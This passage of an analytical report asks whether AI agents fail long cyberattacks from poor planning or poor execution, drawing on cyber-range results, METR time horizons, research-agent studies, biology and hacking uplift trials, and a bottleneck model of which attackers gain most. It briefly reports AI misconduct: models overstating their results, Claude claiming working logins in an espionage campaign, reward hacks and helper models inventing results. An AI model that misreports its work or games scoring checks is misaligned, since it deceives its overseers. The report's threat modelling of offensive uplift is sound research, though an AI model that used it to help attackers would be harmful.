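Here t is the time a skilled human would take and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Humans would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, so a 30% success rate gives a half-life of about 11.5 hours, and 60% gives about 27 hours. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so on a 40-hour attack of the same kind, the two versions of Mythos Preview would succeed 9% and 36% of the time.

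Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them necessary, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same exponential curve to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and notes how close real models come to it. But these puzzles often depend on one correct insight, with no long derivation in which errors could build up. A curve of this shape can evidently appear without a long chain of steps, which weakens Ord's inference.

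AISI's results also fit the half-life poorly. With a half-life of 27 hours, a model should succeed at an eight-hour task about 82% of the time. The chance of solving six such tasks would be about 29%, and the chance of solving each of them five times would be about 0.2%. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's self-contained tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, with a much smaller token budget. The 0.2% figure exaggerates the conflict because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent. Still, an hour of work seems to have been harder for the model on the range than on a single task. This could be because finding a route is a separate difficulty, or because the range contains one unusually hard step.

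#### Why Ord abandoned the constant rate

On 4 February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026) had convinced him that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, which can be written as:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated a k of between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models failed less often overall, but k did not clearly improve with size. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also suggests a falling failure rate. The tasks models could complete with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those they could complete with 50% reliability, whereas a constant failure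 rate would make them only about three times shorter.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to any conclusion drawn from the result of one range:

| Failure rate | Success on a 20-hour attack | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 30% | 11.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Constant (k = 1) | 60% | 27 hours | 24 minutes |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 30% | 8 hours | 25 seconds |
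| Falling (k = 0.6) | 60% | 33 hours | 1.7 minutes |

The last column is unreliable. Hamilton found that METR's usual curve fits the data about as well as his does, and Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% length 20 times longer. Hamilton also warns that longer tasks in the data tend to be more difficult, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate.

If failure rates really fell during a task, accumulated errors would be a poor explanation for failure. Failure would be most likely at the start, perhaps because a model that misunderstands a task goes wrong early. But the rate may only appear to fall, as Ord suggested in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 2 hours and the other half have a half-life of 50 hours. Average success would be 45% on ten-hour tasks and 38% on 20-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave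 45% at ten hours would give only 20% at 20 hours. The failure rate would therefore seem to fall with time, even though it stayed constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like Hamilton's are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise during each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the attempts were independent. Random slips should produce mixed results, so this suggests that many tasks are either within a model's ability or beyond it. Results on Zero Energy were also all or nothing, but those on The Last Ones were not, so slips could explain more of the failures there.

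### Execution with the plan supplied

A more direct approach is to give a model the whole plan and see whether it still fails. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) did this with a deliberately simple task. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the task tested only execution.

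Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy fell on later steps. When the models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven in the main experiment, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge or planning.

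The formula pⁿ would explain some of this decline, but the error rate per turn also rose. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. When the record was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors increased, the models did worse at that turn. Since the length of the record stayed the same, the earlier errors must have caused the later ones. The researchers call this "self-conditioning", and making models larger didn't remove it.

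This is good evidence that errors aren't always independent, although pⁿ assumes they are. It also shows how poor execution could look like poor planning. An agent whose record is full of failed commands might become more likely to issue bad ones, and an observer might reasonably conclude that it had lost track of its plan.

However, self-conditioning is probably a minor problem for the models that now lead hacking tests. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six.

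If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply a p of about 0.9999, and it would fail a 32-step task of this kind only 0.3% of the time, so length alone can't explain why later models often failed The Last Ones. Attack steps are much harder than additions and involve choices. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real tasks offer many possible actions and often more than one good plan. Their scoring also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, which an intruder on an unwatched network has many chances to do.

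#### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested whether a step is equally reliable in short and long tasks. Each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. A small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted each version of all 100 problems eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 31.5 percentage points.

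So p can depend on n, and a success rate measured on short tasks may be too optimistic for long ones. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions. In the long version, failures also came faster in the second half than in the first on at least some problems, the opposite of the pattern Hamilton inferred from METR's data. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading models and hacking.

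Deng and colleagues found a similar problem in a hacking study. A model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when its context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. The later steps of a long attack may therefore be less reliable than the earlier ones, even if they are no harder.

### Whether language models can plan

Sinha and colleagues show that models can fail even with a perfect plan, but older research held that they can't produce a good plan in the first place. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of puzzles in which a model writes out a sequence of moves and a program checks it. In Blocksworld, the best-known puzzle, the moves must rearrange stacks of blocks into a required pattern. GPT-4 did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests.

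The group was still sceptical two years later, when *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering. One test disguised Blocksworld by renaming the objects and moves. After seeing one worked example, an o1 model solved 247 of 600 disguised problems, while a conventional planning program solved all 600. The paper argued that ordinary language models rely on "approximate retrieval", recalling something similar from their training, and that this isn't enough for reliable planning.

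Results from newer models have largely overturned that conclusion. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems without help. The improvement isn't universal, since GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's planning system.

PlanBench had also become too easy to be very informative. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. They generated 360 new problems across eight kinds of puzzle, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 moves. They gave the models no tools and also tested them on versions in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names.

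| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 of 360 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Scrambling the names lowered every language model's score, which suggests that familiar words still help. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone. But on the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after scrambling, so recall can't explain most of its success. Corrêa and colleagues found that leading models could write valid plans of more than 200 moves, though their performance remained uneven. On a puzzle about exploration vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

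Older failures on such puzzles may have come partly from execution errors, because one illegal move invalidates the whole answer. A model that had the right strategy and wrote each move correctly 99% of the time would complete a 200-move plan only 13% of the time. Today's long valid plans therefore require both a workable strategy and very reliable execution.

These results are strong evidence against a general inability to plan. They are weaker evidence about planning a hacking operation, because the puzzles list every object, action and effect in advance, while an intruder has to discover the network along the way.

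### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The clearest test would run the same model on the same range under four conditions. The researchers would supply the plan, reliable tools, both or neither. To see what each explanation implies, suppose that every step requires the model to choose the right action, with probability c, and to carry it out, with probability e, so that p = c × e. For a model that finishes 30% of the time unaided, perfect help would give the following results:

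| Source of the failures | Neither | Plan only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choices | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Bad execution | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Both equally | 30% | 55% | 55% | 100% |

Any help given to the model would be imperfect in practice, so the pattern of results would matter more than the exact figures. If the model still failed often when given both the plan and the tools, the most likely causes would be lost information or the effect of its own earlier errors.

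Earlier hacking studies covered only parts of this design. Cybench's guided runs gave models from 2024 most of a plan. Incalmo supplied tools, but Singer and colleagues built some of the route-finding into them. Deng and colleagues came closest, by adding components to an agent one at a time. Their tests included a practice network of five Windows machines and 104 short web-hacking tasks.

| Version of the agent | Short web tasks solved | Machines taken over |
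|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 2 of 5 |
| With better tools | 68% | 2 of 5 |
| With tools and a planning component | 77% | 3 of 5 |
| With tools, planning and external memory | 85% | 4 of 5 |

Better tools helped on short tasks but not on the network, which supports the view that planning limits longer attacks. However, the planning component was never tested without the better tools, so the experiment can't show what it would have achieved alone. Each improvement on the network was also a gain of only one machine.

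The same study's analysis of 200 failed attempts supports the planning explanation less than its headline figures suggest. Deng and colleagues attribute 42% of failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to complexity barriers. Only 28 of those 58 percentage points come from clearly bad choices, namely committing too early to one route or misjudging when to stop exploring. Another 18 points come from forgetting information, and 12 from failing to connect stages that had each succeeded. Execution seems to have caused more failures than bad choices did, with the remaining 30% falling somewhere between the two. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so the proportions may have changed.

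Studies outside hacking show that researchers can measure planning and execution separately. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), an agent declares what type of plan it will use, and the researchers check whether it follows that plan. Software suited to the declared type made agents much better at following their plans, but the models still didn't reliably choose the best type.

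Carrying out a model's actions for it can also introduce new errors. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra plan for a simulated robot while an "oracle" program carried out each action it chose. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 77.8% of 800 episodes. Some episodes failed because the model had been told that the robot's gripper would reopen after pressing a button. The oracle never reopened it, so the model kept pressing the button. In a hacking experiment, researchers could likewise mistake failures caused by badly described tools for poor planning.

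A supplied plan that specified the exact weakness to exploit would also supply technical knowledge, and one that was too rigid could prevent the model from taking a better route. A list of intermediate goals would be a reasonable compromise. The tools should carry out single actions reliably without choosing a path through the network.

Ten attempts per condition would be far too few to tell a 30% success rate from a 55% one. That would take about 60 attempts per condition, or 240 across the four conditions. A long run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so testing one model on one range would cost about $20,000. A government institute or a large AI company could afford that, though the results might not apply to other networks.

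A fifth condition would test for accumulated errors more directly. The researchers could start the model halfway through the range, with an accurate summary of everything an attacker would know by then, and compare its results with those from attempts where it had reached that point unaided. If it did much better from the clean start, the problem would be its own record of the attack, and neither a better plan nor better tools would fully solve it.

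AISI could provide some evidence without running new attempts by publishing the step at which each failed attempt on The Last Ones stopped. Stopping points scattered along the chain would support the explanation that errors accumulate, while a cluster at one or two steps would suggest particular obstacles. The logs from just before those steps might show whether the model tried the right action and failed, or never identified it.

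## Whether the same pattern appears in software, research and biology

If language models are poor planners in general, they should also struggle with long tasks outside hacking. If they struggle only with hacking, the cause is more likely to be something about networks or the small number of cyber ranges. Other fields also offer kinds of evidence that hacking lacks, including a company's figures on the work its own staff delegate and a randomised trial with human participants.

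### Software tasks with checkable answers

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which are largely about software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses these times to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with 50% success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

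METR needed the harder tasks because the older collection couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit noted in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* since May 2026. Progress may also have sped up a little. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, but that estimate covers a different period and an easier set of tasks.

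The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the human failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also couldn't rule out that METR had hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it was.

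A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The most recent doublings of the time horizon were all above that range, so each probably took more progress than some of the earlier ones.

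These tasks require planning. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Irregular described almost the same skill when it explained why models got lost in networks. A model that often succeeds at a day or more of such work can't be generally unable to keep track of a long job, at least when the goal is clear.

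### Software work that is hard to score

METR's older tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when their work is scored as a whole. The drop under this scoring separates the quality of the work from the ease of scoring it. Some work that passes an automatic test would evidently not satisfy a person who had to use it.

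The November update adds tasks that call for more judgement, meaning the ability to tell whether a result is good without outside confirmation. Models designed new tests of AI systems, and they also graded philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the test designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The two findings on test design are a little hard to reconcile, though a design could presumably meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving at hard-to-score work, but nobody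 has a doubling time for it to compare with 3.6 months.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in everyday work its agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The researchers chose what to delegate, so the increase is hard to interpret. It understates the agents' progress if researchers handed over more difficult work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

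Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, even though coding is supposed to be the models' strongest subject. These results don't fit a simple split between execution and planning. Monitoring a training run can take a long time but involves few choices. Code for serving models must work with a large existing system, and a mistake in it may show up only under heavy use.

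In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google discredit forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam calculates that extrapolating METR's results gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal tasks and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

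A gap that large deserves attention, but tasks that are impossible for reasons unrelated to length can easily distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of delegated tasks failed because the agent lacked access to something or the request made no sense, the agent would need a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks. Naam acknowledges this objection. The 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, not a measurement by METR.

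An agent with a constant failure rate that succeeded at 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete between 1% and 11% of tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46%. If the 12-minute and 46% figures describe roughly the same agents, task length explains rather little of their failure, and the kind of task explains much more. This is further evidence against the view that agents fail at long tasks mainly because errors accumulate.

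### Research without a known answer

The closest parallel to Irregular's description of models lost in a network comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference.

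The agent did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for problems such as a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

| Failure | What the agents did | Closest category |
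|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the standard | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as findings | Judgement |
| Responding poorly to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed their claims | Judgement and planning |
| Not turning back | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, then never fundamentally changed approach | Planning |
| Managing time and money badly | Finished with more than half the model budget unspent | Planning |
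| Forgetting instructions | Exceeded page limits and ignored rules about time for exploration | Memory |

Planning is part of the problem. In the personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours because the first method gave some encouraging results. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time defending the conclusion that no good detector could exist. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted that project with a different scaffold and made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

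Judgement may be the deeper problem, though, because an agent has no reason to backtrack until it recognises that it is failing. The agents sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues wonder whether such a reviewer could help to train better researchers. Because both papers deserved rejection, they can't tell whether it recognises quality or just rejects everything.

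An intruder on a cyber range faces a much easier version of this problem. GPT-6.2 Astra could confirm that it had succeeded on Zero Energy by recovering the administrator's stored password, but no similar test proves that a paper is good. The study's agents backtracked locally, by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but failed to decide when a whole project needed a new direction. That decision is closer to strategic planning than to finding a route.

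The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Still, bias does not easily explain the contrast with engineering, particularly since a similar setup with an older model had built and released an iPhone app by itself.

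Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on a research problem with a numerical result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. Both fell far short. Fable 5's result is weak evidence about what AI can do because, as Kirgis and colleagues mention, Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method.

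#### Whether the agents reported their results honestly

Some apparent successes in long tasks could be failures that the model misreported. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Similarly, in the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude told the attackers it had logins that turned out not to work.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same thing in the raw records and found almost the opposite. The main agent dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Helper models invented or misrepresented a result five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. So dishonest reporting can't explain why these two papers failed. A conclusion can still be wrong when every number in it is accurate. One of the original authors complained, for example, that the agent had gone from a few failed signals to the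 claim that no signal could work.

### Running a simulated business

A long job can be open-ended and still have a simple score. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the start-up Andon Labs, has models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each model starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. These tasks are easy on any given day, but the benchmark tests whether a model can keep making sensible decisions over a run of more than 20 million tokens.

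Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a good profit on average, but its worst run ended with less money than it started with, and every model had some runs that broke down. A typical breakdown began with a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run, Claude believed it had closed the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to have caused them. A better explanation is that the models failed to recover from a wrong belief.

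Scores then rose quickly. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 started with $500 on the successor test, Vending-Bench 2, and finished a simulated year with about $5,000 on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with the same amount and finished with about $8,000. A model can earn more by negotiating better prices as well as by staying coherent, so the score doesn't measure planning alone. But a model that regularly lost track of its task could hardly have earned that much, which suggests that the collapses of early 2025 were not a lasting limit.

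### Biology, where people have to do the steps

Laboratory biology reverses the usual division of labour in AI-assisted hacking. A model can suggest what to do and in what order, but a person has to handle the cells and equipment. If novices lacked only knowledge and plans, a model should help them a great deal.

The same pattern appears in biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with access to language models to novices with only the internet. Accuracy was over 17% with models and about 5% without. The study describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement, which is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates. The exception was a test with long written answers, where novices did about as well without models as with them.

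Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the equivalent experiment in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the procedure and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

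The trial's main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit on this measure. Among individual tasks, the strongest evidence of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though this difference could still be due to chance (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier.

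So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, they pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore moderately reduce the chance of success or substantially increase it, but an improvement of more than threefold, like the one on computer-based questions, looks unlikely for these models.

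Participants with models also got further before failing. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This fits the idea that models help people plan and start a procedure, while manual skill limits how many finish it. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see a task being done.

But the trial can't show how much poor hands-on skill alone held participants back, because the models also gave them bad advice. For DNA assembly, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices were badly placed to notice such errors. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells, and participants' belief that the models were helping declined over the eight weeks.

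Participants used models that are now well over a year old, starting with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 and getting GPT-5 only in August. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their estimate as the worst case, partly because better tools or automated laboratory equipment could change the result. Participants also never combined the tasks into one continuous project, so the trial doesn't measure the long-term planning that a campaign requires.

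Hacking usually gives faster feedback than laboratory work. A mistake in growing cells may take days to appear, and a novice may not recognise it. When a command fails on a computer, an error usually appears within seconds, and the model that chose the command can read the error and try again. An AI system attacking a network therefore doesn't need a person to carry out its commands, and it gets far more practice in one attempt than a laboratory novice gets in eight weeks.

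### Why automatic checks matter

Automatic checking explains the difference between the software and research results better than task length does, since both sets of results involve long tasks. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A developer can repeat this training millions of times when a program checks the answers, but it is much harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

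Being able to check results isn't sufficient, however. Epoch AI's models could measure how well each training method worked, but their methods still fell far short of the human one. Each measurement required an experiment that cost money, so the models could afford relatively few, and they also had to think of something worth measuring. Automatic checks can also be wrong, so METR has to search its results for "reward hacks", in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

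Hacking looks more like software than research in this respect. Trying a password shows whether it works, and a range can automatically confirm that a model has reached its objective. A developer could reward a model for completing a whole route through a simulated network, just as it could for solving a single CTF challenge. Operational planning can therefore be trained this way too, which may be one reason range scores rose so soon after single-task scores.

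Staying hidden is harder to check, but a simulated network can include detection software and penalise a model for every alarm. Strategic planning is the hardest to check, because a criminal's choice of victim may take months to pay off and depends on facts that no simulation contains. If checkability drives progress, models should keep improving at finding routes, improve at stealth as simulated defenders become more realistic, and improve most slowly at choosing targets and purposes. That prediction rests on a pattern across a handful of fields whose tasks differ in many other ways. METR's comparison of automatic and holistic scoring comes closest to isolating the effect of the check, but it only concerns how evaluators measure success, not how developers train models.

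## Which attackers gain most

AI helps an attacker most when it supplies a skill the attacker lacks. AI that executes well but doesn't plan well is therefore worth different amounts to a spy agency, a criminal gang and a beginner. AI that also planned well would change who benefits most.

### A bottleneck model with invented numbers

Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the attacker both plans it well and carries it out well, and that the two are independent. Then:

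chance of success = planning × execution

Each factor is a probability between 0 and 1. The lower one is the bottleneck, because raising it adds more to the product than raising the other by the same amount. All the numbers in the table are invented. AI first lifts everyone's execution to 0.8, then lifts planning to 0.7 for anyone below that level.

| Attacker | Planning | Execution | Success without AI | With AI execution | With AI execution and planning |
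|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State team | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Criminal group | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

If AI improves only execution, the criminal group gains most in absolute terms. Its chance of success rises by 20 percentage points, compared with 16 for the state team and 7.5 for the novice. The novice gains most in relative terms, with a sixteenfold increase, while the criminal group's chance doubles and the state team's rises by a third. Even after this increase, the novice still fails 92% of the time.

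The gain from better execution equals the attacker's planning score multiplied by the improvement in execution. The novice's execution improves by 0.75, almost twice as much as the criminal group's, but the novice's planning score is 0.1, so the gain is only 0.075.

AI that also plans removes this limit. In this example, the novice's chance of success then rises by more than 55 percentage points in total, the criminal group's by 36 and the state team's by 16. Adding AI planning to AI execution accounts for 48 of those points for the novice, 16 for the criminal group and none for the state team, which already planned better than the AI. The dispute about a planning gap therefore matters most for threat models about novices.

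#### How many campaigns one operator can run

AI also saves time. Suppose that a campaign takes an operator 100 hours, of which 80 go on execution and 20 on planning. If AI did all the execution, the operator could run five campaigns in the time that one used to take. If it also did all but one hour of the planning, the operator could run 100. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Attacker | Successes per 100 hours without AI | With AI execution | With AI execution and planning |
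|---|---|---|---|
| State team | 0.48 | 3.2 | 64 |
| Criminal group | 0.20 | 2.0 | 56 |
| Novice | 0.005 | 0.4 | 56 |

Now the state team gains most in absolute terms from AI that only executes, because it plans each of its extra campaigns well. Human planning time also limits the number of campaigns. While each one needs 20 hours of a person's attention, the operator can't run more than five, however much execution improves. This is why the few minutes operators spent on each approval in the 2025 espionage campaign matter more than the exact share of the work Claude did.

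A state team may have little use for 64 break-ins, though, since it usually wants information from a few particular organisations. It might use the extra capacity to make repeated attempts at difficult targets. A criminal group that doesn't care which organisations it robs can use all 64 break-ins.

#### What the bottleneck model leaves out

Very good execution reduces the need for a plan, so multiplying planning by execution probably exaggerates how much poor planning holds back an attacker with excellent execution.

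The calculation also treats all targets as equally difficult. Skilled attackers would probably use AI to attack better-defended organisations, and their success rate might then not rise even though they did more damage. Defenders have AI too, and it may help some organisations more than others.

The last column of each table uses a single score for planning, which assumes that AI can plan strategy as well as a route through the network. If AI plans only the route, and the novice has a one in ten chance of picking a victim who will pay and then collecting the money safely, the novice's chance of profiting falls from 56% to about 6%. Attackers who want only to cause disruption don't have to collect any money, so AI that can plan routes but not strategy may help them more than it helps attackers who want to profit.

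### Novices with chatbots and with agents

RAND, an American research organisation, has run two studies that test part of this. AISI commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The study divided 157 people into two roughly equal groups and gave one group access to leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack chains involving networks, operating systems and software weaknesses.

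On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and the estimated effects on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Even if every participant had tried the easiest chain and the two skill groups were equal in size, each comparison would have had about 40 people per side. The margin of error would be roughly 20 points on the 18-point gain, and nearly 30 points on the difference between the 18-point and 5-point gains.

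The larger gain for novices can be reconciled with the bottleneck model, in which better execution alone gives the novice the smallest absolute gain. Each chain consisted of a series of questions, so the designers had probably supplied part of the plan. If everyone has a good plan, the person with the weakest execution gains most from help with execution. A novice carrying out a real attack wouldn't be given part of the plan.

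AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving their work equally at every step. The bottleneck model does not account for whether a person starts at all. Onboarding matters in a threat model mainly because it could increase the number of people who attempt attacks.

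Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although these differences weren't significant either. The figures may understate the time saved. If AI helped some weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, their slow times would have raised the AI group's average.

Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The same people might therefore have done somewhat better with a model that never refused.

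#### The same challenges a few months later

The second study removed most of the human work. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while participants in the first study had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. The full set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

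The agent used newer models and also ran its own commands. Giving novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot would show how much each of these changes mattered. Running its own commands could easily matter a great deal, because a person using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the command, notice what went wrong and describe it. A weak participant can fail at any of these steps, much as in the biology trial.

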